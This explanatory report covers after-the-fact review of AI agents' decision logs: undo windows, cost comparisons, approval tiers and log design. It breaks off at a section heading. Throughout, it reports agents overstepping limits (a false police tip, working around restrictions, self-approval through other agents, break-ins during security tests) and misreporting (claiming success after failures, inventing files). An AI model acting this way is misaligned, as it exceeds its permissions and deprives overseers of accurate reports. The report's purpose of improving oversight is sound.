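# Reviewing AI agents' decision logs after the fact, and the risk of rubber-stamping

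## What deferred review of an agent's decision log is

In deferred review, a person checks an AI agent's decisions after the agent has acted on them, while the agent continues working. The reviewer usually starts from a decision log, a list of the choices the agent made during a task, written for a person to read afterwards. Like an auditor checking last month's payments, the reviewer may find a mistake too late to undo it.

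*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. Definitions vary, but this report uses that one because it is practical. A person gives the agent a goal and perhaps some limits. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. In a long task this loop can run hundreds of times.

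Most of those steps, such as opening a file or looking up a price, decide very little, but some decide things the user never specified. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the analysis describes. That choice may be reasonable, but the user may still have wanted a say in it. As people hand over longer tasks, they stop making such choices themselves and instead have to notice which ones the agent made.

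### Trace, log and rationale

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent needs to buy 200 air filters. It asks two suppliers for prices and orders from the second. This purchase can leave three kinds of record.

The surrounding software records every tool call and its result in the action trace, without the agent's help. If an agent requests prices from two suppliers and orders from one, the trace contains both requests, the replies, the order and the confirmation number. The decision log contains one line, which records that the agent chose Supplier B over Supplier A. The rationale is the reason the agent gives in its own words, such as B's ability to deliver by Thursday.

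The log and the trace can differ. The trace might show that the agent never asked Supplier A for a delivery date, in which case the rationale in the log is at best incomplete. Or the log might not mention the filters, because the agent did not treat the choice of supplier as a decision. A trace does not depend on the agent's account of itself, but it is long, and Sun and colleagues point out that the evidence for a single choice is often scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. A log is short because the agent has already selected what goes into it. The rationale is the hardest of the three to check, since a trace shows what the agent did but only sometimes why.

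### Approving, watching and reviewing later

Deferred review is one of three common ways for a person to oversee an agent. The three differ in when the person acts and what the person can still change.

| | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | Before the action | The agent waits | The action itself |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | The agent carries on | The current action, if the person is quick enough, and the rest of the task |
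| Deferred review | After the action | The action stands | Whatever is still reversible, and how the agent behaves next time |

With blocking approval, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the answer and resumes based on it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, allows either a rule written in advance for certain actions or a signal during the run, such as rising cost, to trigger the pause. It also warns that people review less well when requests are very frequent or hurried.

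*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these arrangements by the person's causal role. A person is a gate if the process can't produce an output without their approval, and a switch if they can step in but the process doesn't need them. A computer that acts only once a person approves has a gate, while one that acts unless the person objects within a minute has a switch. The difference is easy to miss because the two screens can look nearly identical.

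Within the second group, Baum and Laux distinguish live from later oversight by whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If the company holds all of the night's orders until someone has read them at eight in the morning, that is still live oversight. If the orders went out at two, someone reading them at eight can only influence future orders, for instance by lowering a spending limit or rewriting the agent's instructions.

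This scheme only briefly covers decisions that have taken effect but can still be reversed. A supplier who has not yet shipped will often cancel an order without charge, so a decision that took effect at two may still be reversible at eight. The time during which someone can reverse a decision at acceptable cost is its undo window, and much of the practical value of a deferred review depends on reading entries before their windows close. For a step that nobody can reverse, a later check only documents what happened. Even when a decision is still reversible, the agent may have acted on it further. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how, if an agent keeps acting while a question is pending, the rejection may arrive after later steps have built on the disputed one. For example, a reviewer might cancel an order for filters at eight and find that the agent booked a contractor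 at three to install them.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly pure case of review with no undo window. The study followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they read logged conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. By then the students already had the assistant's answers, and the lecturer changed the assistant in response to the comments only once, near the end. Faas and colleagues expect such work to become more common, because separating the check from the moment of action lets a few people cover a large volume of activity.

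People still monitor agents live after they stop approving each step. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which requires being at the screen. They did so in around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which are interrupted more often.

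### Why deferred review spread

Review is deferred mainly because tasks now take longer than people are willing to sit and watch. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and every command. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode hands most of those permission decisions to an automated check.

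*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the use of auto mode at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. One engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and in the morning he had three pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before merging. According to the same account, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic is writing about its own product and selected the customers, and the ninefold increase is partly a direct result of removing approval prompts. The overnight run still illustrates when deferred review is needed, because nobody was awake to approve the agent's actions.

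Such runs were rare at the start of 2026. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the extreme tail was long and growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover interactive sessions in one product and are now almost a year old.

Measurements of what models can do alone point to much longer tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. According to a July report by the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond the range where METR trusts the test. These hours measure how long the task would take a person, and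 an agent may need far less time. Someone who saw only the finished work could not have told which estimate applied.

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic says that waiting for a human during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to pose a question to a person or making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working productively in the meantime. A decision log makes choices clear but doesn't make them reversible. For example, if an agent pays a non-refundable deposit, logging the payment doesn't recover the money.

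Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, the typical example being an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context. A long task can still include several irreversible actions: at that rate, a run of 1,000 calls would include about eight.

### A purchasing agent's night

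The purchasing agent is the running example from here on, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In one night it logs 400 decisions. Eight of them are consequential, meaning that an error would be costly, hard to undo, or harmful to people outside the task. Examples include signing a year-long supply contract and replacing a certified safety part with a cheaper one. The other 392 are minor, such as reordering printer paper.

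The agent sorts its own log. It flags some entries for attention and files the rest as routine.

| | Flagged | Filed as routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless | 14 | 378 | 392 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The two consequential decisions in the routine pile are misfiled. "Misfiled" here includes both honest mistakes and deliberate concealment, which look the same to the reviewer.

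One person reviews the log in the morning and has an hour, which is enough for 40 entries at 90 seconds each. That could cover all 20 flagged entries and 20 of the 380 routine ones, or some other split. The reviewer does not have the table above, and the log does not mark the two entries that are in the wrong group. All eight consequential decisions may be sound, and there may be errors in less consequential ones, such as the paper order.

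### What counts as rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is signing off without doing the checking that a signature implies. Baum and Laux say that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without real judgment is not an overseer, even if the process cannot continue without that approval.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws this line for hiring software. Under the test in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence over a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, rather than simply apply the system's output. In the worked case, a tool grades job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as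 rubber-stamped and therefore as solely automated, although a human entered each one. If the influence has to come before the decision applies, even a careful deferred review of decisions that have already taken effect would seem not to qualify.

The hiring case also shows the limits of a signature as evidence. The manager's click looks the same in the record for a green candidate, whose answers the manager read, as for a red one, so the click alone doesn't show whether the manager checked the decision or rubber-stamped it.

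A low rejection rate is only slightly more informative, because a reviewer who looks properly at good decisions will let them stand. Baum and Laux count this as a large part of effective oversight, since the same reviewer would have stopped a bad decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, proposes the stricter rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing.

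That rule seems right over a long period, but applying it to a single night can wrongly fault a perfect reviewer. Suppose 1% of the purchasing agent's entries are wrong, independently of one another, and a reviewer who misses nothing reads 40 at random. The chance that all 40 are fine is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so on about two nights out of three this reviewer correctly rejects nothing. Over 20 nights, or 800 entries, the chance of finding no errors falls to about one in 3,000, so luck is no longer a good explanation for rejecting nothing. This calculation needs an error rate measured independently of the reviewer.

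Review speed misleads in a similar way, because entries need such different amounts of time. Reordering paper at last month's price takes perhaps five seconds to check, while a year-long contract might take ten minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available for the decision, which is useful for spotting a queue that nobody could get through properly but less useful for judging one person. Suppose two reviewers each have an hour for 40 entries. One clears 35 easy entries in three minutes, which leaves more than 11 minutes for each of the other five. That reviewer is probably doing a better job than a colleague who gives every entry 90 seconds, but their median would be five seconds, which on a dashboard looks like someone clicking through.

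## Deciding which decisions can wait for review

Before a deferred review can start, someone has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Even a rough comparison of the expected loss from acting first and from asking first shows which decisions can wait.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order $5,000 worth of air filters at 8 p.m., and the reviewer reads the log at 8 a.m. the next day. The filters might be the wrong size.

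| Symbol | Meaning | Filter order |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the decision is wrong | 2% |
| q | Chance that the reviewer catches the error | 50% |
| L(T) | Loss if the reviewer finds the error after T hours | $200 after 12 hours (a cancellation fee) |
| L(never) | Loss if nobody finds it | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of stopping to ask | $3 |

Deferring costs p[q·L(T) + (1 − q)·L(never)], which is 0.02 × (0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $5,000) = $52.

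Asking first costs c + p(1 − q)·L(never), which is $3 + 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $53.

These are averages over many such orders, and on these numbers the agent should place the order without asking. Errors that nobody catches account for $50 of the total in both cases, because the person who approves the order in advance also misses half of them. The comparison therefore depends only on p·q·L(T), the expected cost of catching errors late, which is $2 here, and c, the cost of asking, which is $3.

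Suppose the order is the same except that the supplier accepts no cancellations or returns. An error found in the morning then costs $5,000, as much as one that nobody finds. Deferring review costs 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, while asking first still costs $53, so the agent should ask first.

The break-even point is L(T) = c/(p·q), or $300 for this order. This is the "acceptable cost" in the definition of an undo window, so the window for the filters stays open until reversing the order would cost more than $300. If the supplier ships at noon and a return then costs $900, a reviewer who starts at eight is in time. If the agent placed the same order on a Friday evening and nobody read the log until Monday, the review would come too late.

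The burden of asking also depends on the hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that compete for a person's attention, divides this burden into a fee for the answer and a penalty for every period spent waiting. At night, the waiting penalty is likely to be the larger part. In the model, an agent that lacks a piece of information should ask at once if the fee is small, and keep looking while it waits for the answer. If the fee is large, it should search for longer before asking. For instance, the purchasing agent could look up the size of the last filters it bought, which lowers p with almost no effort.

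Some losses have no obvious monetary value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which makes a similar comparison with separate losses for interruptions, questions, wrong actions and privacy, recommends either fixing the weights in advance or reporting each loss in its own units. Fixing the weights in advance seems important, because someone who wants fewer interruptions can always find a value of c that justifies having fewer. In practice, a company would do the calculation once for each kind of action, not for each order.

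### Whether people catch more before or after

The calculation so far used one value of q for both kinds of review, but there is no particular reason to expect their catch rates to be the same. The next table keeps the morning reviewer at 50% and changes only the catch rate of the person who approves orders in advance.

| Catch rate of the approver | Asking first | Deferring, refundable order | Deferring, non-refundable order |
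|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $63 | $52 | $100 |
| 50% | $53 | $52 | $100 |
| 60% | $43 | $52 | $100 |

For the refundable order, one percentage point of difference in catch rate is worth $1, which is the entire gap between the two options. The better choice therefore depends on a number that few companies will have measured. The non-refundable order is much less sensitive to catch rates. The morning reviewer can't recover anything, so asking is worth the $3 per question as long as the approver catches more than 3% of errors.

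It isn't clear whether approval in advance or review afterwards would catch more mistakes. Someone approving an order in advance sees only a proposal and may be distracted. The morning reviewer can see what happened next, such as a supplier's confirmation that lists the wrong size, but has 400 entries to get through. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors for other agents, separately measures how well they diagnose a failed run afterwards and how well they decide, before each irreversible action, whether to step in. Live supervisors also lose credit for interrupting a run that would have succeeded. The cost formulas leave out such false alarms, so they somewhat understate the cost of asking.

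Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case for checking afterwards in *GoEX*, which describes software for running actions that a language model proposes. At the time, people normally checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that code is notoriously hard to understand by reading, and that judging the result is often much easier. They called checking the result "post-facto validation" and said the user must be able to undo the action or, where that is impossible, must know that the damage is limited.

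*GoEX* also acknowledges that its argument doesn't hold everywhere. Tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, it says, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Purchasing needs both kinds of check, because a delivery note makes it easy to see that the agent ordered the wrong number of filters but doesn't show whether it compared suppliers fairly. *GoEX* proposes a design and argues for it, but doesn't test whether people catch more errors when they review afterwards. Two years later, products such as Claude Code's auto mode have made it ordinary for agents to act before review, but the two conditions are still the right ones to ask about.

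### What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody has arranged a way to undo it. For files and databases, this can be a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state. Patil and colleagues used the version-control program Git for files and offered two methods for databases. In one, the model writes a reverse operation, and the software tests it on a small mock database. In the other, the database holds the change open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Holding the change open guarantees that the user can roll it back before committing, but it slows the system down and may make other users wait. A reverse operation avoids the wait but works only if the model wrote it correctly.

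Snapshots can't undo effects outside the company's own systems. Restoring last night's database doesn't recall an order a supplier has already received. For such cases, software can record a compensating action, a second step that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to database research from 1987, which paired each step of a long transaction with one that counteracts it. It classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much, which is essentially the same test as the cost comparison.

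Compensation often doesn't fully undo a mistake. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipient may have acted on the notification before the cancellation arrives. The design's undo screen therefore marks every effect the software can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one. Reviewers who can undo an agent's actions need the same information.

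Undoing an action can also cause new errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that, after a restore, rebuild a request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. If the purchasing agent returns to its state before the filter order and tries again, the supplier could receive two orders. The paper also notes that Planarian, a system that combines local snapshots with compensating actions for remote changes, works only if those actions exist and succeed. *GoEX* records whether each new kind of reversal worked, on the principle that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once", but even one failed reversal is too many for a $5,000 order. Companies should probably test a reversal before relying on it.

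It is often easier to hold an action back than to reverse it. Pull requests do this for code. A dry run, which Patil and colleagues wanted more services to offer, previews the result of a request without carrying it out. Emails can be delayed too. The purchasing agent could write them all night into an outbox that sends them at nine, giving the reviewer an hour to stop any of them. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is live oversight because the review comes before the effect, even though the agent never has to stop working.

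An action can go out of date while it waits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a service that checks proposals at the moment they would take effect and rejects stale ones. For example, an email accepting Thursday's price shouldn't go out on Friday if the price has changed.

Where none of this is possible, a company can limit the size of the loss. Patil and colleagues did so with permissions, such as letting an agent read email but not send it. A spending cap works similarly. With the values of p, q and c above, deferring costs no more than asking if the possible loss is at most $300, even when the order is non-refundable. However, capping the price doesn't always limit the loss, because a $40 part that fails in a safety system can cost far more. A cap on single orders also does little to limit the total when an agent places 30 of them, so the company needs a cap on the whole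 night's spending too.

Such arrangements seem to be uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments. People setting up a review should therefore assume that an outside action is irreversible until someone has shown that it can be undone.

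### Tiers based on reversibility

An agent can't work from a separate calculation for each of 400 decisions, so companies group actions into tiers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but an operator gets a notification. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The purchasing agent could then reorder printer paper by itself, place the refundable filter order and notify whoever is on duty, and wait for approval before paying a non-refundable deposit.

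Impact matters because the two kinds of review probably catch different shares of errors, and nobody knows how big the difference is. If the shares were equal, L(never) would cancel out of the comparison and only reversibility would matter. One percentage point of catch rate is worth $1 on a $5,000 loss and $100 on a $500,000 loss. For large decisions, it therefore makes sense to ask first unless there is good evidence that later review works as well.

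*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also has a category of actions that the software always blocks. For the purchasing agent, this might include changing a supplier's bank details. The software checks the blocking rules first, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. That default is sensible because an action nobody anticipated goes to a person.

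There is less agreement on how strict to be with small actions. A second guidance page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a stricter baseline in which only read-only operations run without approval and even low-risk changes need one reviewer. At $3 a question, the purchasing agent's 392 minor decisions would cost $1,176 a night. The same page warns that sending everything to people produces rubber-stamp approvals. To avoid this, it suggests letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as one brand of paper from one supplier in a fixed quantity. It advises against approving every future action of a given type, since that removes human oversight from the whole class.

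The tiers work only if the software applies them correctly, which depends partly on whether a fixed rule or the agent itself assigns the tier. When nobody answers a request for approval, AWS recommends passing the question to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. If silence counted as approval, a request sent at midnight about the non-refundable order would lead to the order being placed first and reviewed afterward, at a cost of $100 instead of $53.

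### What late reading costs

The calculations above assume that someone reads the log after 12 hours, but it can take much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

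In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a message claiming to recall someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days.

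Sorting by risk contributed to the delay. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached "lower-risk" scenarios such as this one last. Starting with the most dangerous material is reasonable, but a decision wrongly placed in the lowest tier then gets the longest delay as well as the least attention. A rule based on the type of action might have worked better here than one based on whether the agent considers something destructive. AWS, for example, lists external communications among the higher-risk operations that need stricter approval.

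Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. For the false tip, that was mostly luck, because the police department's systems marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. A phone call the next morning could have withdrawn the tip before a detective read it, and because of the spam filter, a call in October still could have. If a detective had read it in July and questioned someone, no later call could have fully repaired that. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, which in effect moves a whole class of actions from deferred review to blocked.

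A late review also lets the same mistake happen again, which the formula for a single decision doesn't account for. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Novaknown cites a report that one was submitted in May and the other 19 in August. If those dates are right, someone who read the May run promptly could have prevented the August submissions.

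In a related test, Claude had instructions to fill out forms and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its report to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's definition, which is that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An instruction to stop and ask is therefore weaker than software that prevents the agent from submitting.

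Keeping complete records also doesn't ensure that anyone finds an error in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up nothing else as severe.

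### When later decisions build on an unreviewed one

An agent's action can become impossible to undo even if nothing changes in the outside world, because the agent itself keeps working. Patil and colleagues listed this among the problems of delayed feedback.

If cancelling the contractor whom the purchasing agent booked at three in the morning costs $400, a reviewer who finds that the filters are the wrong size must now cancel both the booking and the filter order, and L(12 hours) rises from $200 to $600. Deferring the filter order then costs $56, compared with $53 for asking. The supplier's terms haven't changed, but the booking effectively closed the window at three, five hours before the reviewer started work.

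The chance of an error also grows with each decision. If ten earlier decisions each have an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. An irreversible action that depends on all ten carries that risk, even if the final step looks routine. When the agent asks for approval of such a step, the request should list the earlier decisions behind it. AWS recommends including the execution history in any approval request. However, this gives the approver more to check, and they may well catch a smaller share of errors when one question covers ten decisions than when it covers one.

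Repairing a chain is harder than reversing a single entry. *Always-On Agents* points out that most of the systems it surveyed have no bounded set of decisions to repair once a record turns out to be bad. The reviewer who rejects the filters can't easily tell which of the next 300 entries relied on them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others when several agents work at once.

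Correcting the agent's information does not undo the changes it has already made either, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out in its study of agents that back up and try again. Even after a successful undo, the agent's notes may still describe the cancelled state, so the purchasing agent could schedule an installation for filters that are no longer coming.

The cheapest remedy is usually to hold back the dependent step. The agent can order the refundable filters at 8 p.m., leave the contractor's booking as a draft, and work on unrelated purchases overnight. Another option is to review the log sooner. If reversing an error in the filter order would cost $50 at 11 p.m. but $200 in the morning, a check at 11 p.m. saves on average 0.02 × 0.5 × $150, or $1.50 per order. That isn't worth staying up for one order, but 100 similar orders would save $150, which may well pay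 for half an hour of someone's time that evening.

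## Recording what the agent did, and how its reports depart from the record

A reviewer who reads an entry before its undo window closes can still miss an error that the entry doesn't show. Suppose the purchasing agent logs its filter order like this:

> Ordered replacement air filters from Supplier B, which offered the best terms. Order confirmed.

All of this could be true even if the wrong filters are on their way. To check, the reviewer would have to find the order, the supplier's reply and the original instruction in the trace, which would probably take far longer than 90 seconds. A more useful entry puts that evidence in one place and separates what the software recorded from what the agent wrote.

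| Field | Source | Filter order |
|---|---|---|
| Action as executed | Software | 8:02 p.m., order to Supplier B: 200 filters, 20 × 25 × 2 inches, $5,000 |
| State before | Software | No open filter orders, $9,000 left in the night's budget |
| State after | Software | Supplier's confirmation: 200 filters, 20 × 25 × 1 inches, $5,000. Budget left: $4,000 |
| Instruction relied on | Agent selects, software copies | "Order 200 filters for Building 2, to arrive by Friday" |
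| Assumptions | Agent | Building 2 takes the same size as in the last order (not checked) |
| Alternatives rejected | Agent | Supplier A, $4,700 (did not ask for a delivery date) |
| How to undo | Software, from the supplier's terms | Cancel by noon for $200. Returns after that cost $900 |
| Later decisions that depend on this one | Agent links, software lists | Installer booked at 3 a.m., $400 to cancel |
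| Trace | Software | Steps 212 to 231 |

The agent ordered two-inch filters, but the supplier confirmed one-inch filters. A reviewer who starts at eight can see this in seconds and has four hours left to cancel. The reviewer can also see two questions that the short version obscured: whether anyone knows what size Building 2 takes, and whether Supplier A could have delivered by Friday for $300 less.

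An entry this long would be excessive for a purchase of printer paper, so the software can collect the same fields for every purchase but show only the item and the price until the reviewer opens the rest.

### What the software should record

Software should fill in every field it can observe, because an agent may not know what its actions did. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated a working attack. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where the report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results.

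These reports are more useful as evidence of how people miss damage to files than of how often agents cause it. They can't show how often it happens, because they come mostly from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it. Newer models may also do less damage. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

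User review played a part in 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files, and a few cases involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Another prompt showed several lines of shell code that replaced one word in one file. Zhong and colleagues studied prompts that appear before an action, but a log that lists the same commands would be just as hard to review afterwards. The filter entry therefore needs the supplier's confirmation as well as the order.

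Software can record an agent's changes to files automatically. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's files and holds the agent's changes in a separate area. Whenever the agent creates, replaces, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS adds a line to a journal with the file's location and what was there before. By default it also marks the end of each command, so a user can trace a change to the command that caused it. When the agent finishes, YoloFS replays the journal, compares the result with the original files and shows the user the net changes. The user then accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do.

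Git offers something similar, but it doesn't track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, and 42% of the harmful cases reached beyond the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can overwrite. A decision log has the same weakness if the agent can edit old entries. The agent should be able to add entries, including corrections, but not change or delete existing ones.

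Seeing the effects helps the agent too. Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and the system held them for the user to judge. The test was small and run by the system's own designers, but it suggests that some wrong reports come from missing information and that better feedback could prevent them.

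YoloFS can only observe files. For a purchase, the state after the action has to come from the supplier's confirmation or the company's order system. If the agent summarizes the confirmation, the reviewer again has to trust the agent's account.

### What only the agent can supply

Software can't observe an agent's assumptions, or options the agent considered and dropped without acting on them, but it can check parts of the log fields where the agent reports them. If the agent writes that it compared two suppliers, the trace should contain two requests for prices. An accurate list of alternatives still doesn't establish that the agent chose for the reason it stated.

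For the instruction field, the agent has to identify which instruction it relied on, but the software should copy the exact words and link to the message they came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the developer's tests of the new models, describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic's monitoring caught these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In a log, a paraphrase such as "the user approved urgent purchases" could hide such an overstatement.

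Records of approval should come from the approval system for a similar reason. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's noticeably frequent tendency to shortcut human approval, for example by creating other agents to approve its work. An entry that reads "approved" therefore needs the name of the person who approved the work, and the agent shouldn't write the entry.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a good example of what an agent should write. Anthropic gave its models a small program and asked them to add a median age to its output. The program counted missing ages as zero, which distorted the average. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user what it had changed and why. It said the correction went slightly beyond the request and supplied the line of code that would restore the old behavior. Mythos 5 noticed the same flaw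 but kept it, calling it a "convention". It warned that the zeros pulled both figures down and offered a one-line fix. Both answers let the user decide, but a hurried reviewer could easily take "convention" to mean that somebody had chosen to count missing ages as zero.

The agent should write these fields when it makes the decision. In 28 of the 290 file-damage reports, the agent had lost the user's instructions from its working memory, for instance when the software condensed a long session. It could lose an assumption the same way. If the agent guesses a filter size at eight in the evening and writes its log at six in the morning, it may have no record that the size was a guess.

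### Failures that agents report as successes

A reviewer also needs to know how far to trust the fields the agent writes. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when a task can't be done. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from workplace research on subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors.

Their definition compares the agent's final report R with its trace τ. For a goal g, the function Φ equals 1 if the evidence indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. Upward deception occurs when

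Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, this means the report implies success where the trace shows failure. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It also leaves out some things a reviewer would care about. If the purchasing agent buys the right filters but cancels another order without mentioning it, both values are 1 and the formula doesn't detect the omission.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or unsuitable files. An honest agent would have reported the problem. GPT-5 judged the answers and accepted any that disclosed the problem or the true source of the information. The table shows how often the models disclosed neither.

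| Problem | Behavior counted | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Does not report the failure | 27.5% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Does not report the gap | 55.0% | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the similar file without disclosing it | 2.5% | 53.6% | 90.0% |
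| There is no tool for downloading the file | Does not report the failure | 30.0% | 72.1% | 97.5% |
| The file does not exist online | Does not report the failure | 0% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

Some agents went further and created the missing file themselves, using the name the user had asked for and giving no sign that it was invented. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those where the file didn't exist. GPT-5 also often created the missing file but nearly always labeled it as synthetic, which counted as honest in the study.

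Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems greatly reduced misreporting. In a follow-up with three of the models that had misreported most, the rate fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. Guo and colleagues describe the reductions as limited, which seems too pessimistic for an instruction that takes so little effort to add. But a reviewer couldn't rely on an agent that still misreports between a quarter and half of its failures.

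The format of the answer mattered about as much. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, failure to report problems fell from 88% to 48%, from 95% to 73% and from 88% to 53%. This is a problem for log design because log entries have fixed fields. If the form requires a delivery date from every rejected supplier, an agent that never asked for one may invent it. Each field the agent fills in should therefore accept answers such as "not checked" or "unknown", and the instructions should make clear that these are acceptable. Nobody seems to have tested this on decision logs.

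The models in the study are now more than a year old. The tasks were also designed to be impossible, so the results show what happens once something has gone wrong. They don't measure how much of an ordinary log is false.

### How often descriptions mismatch ordinary work

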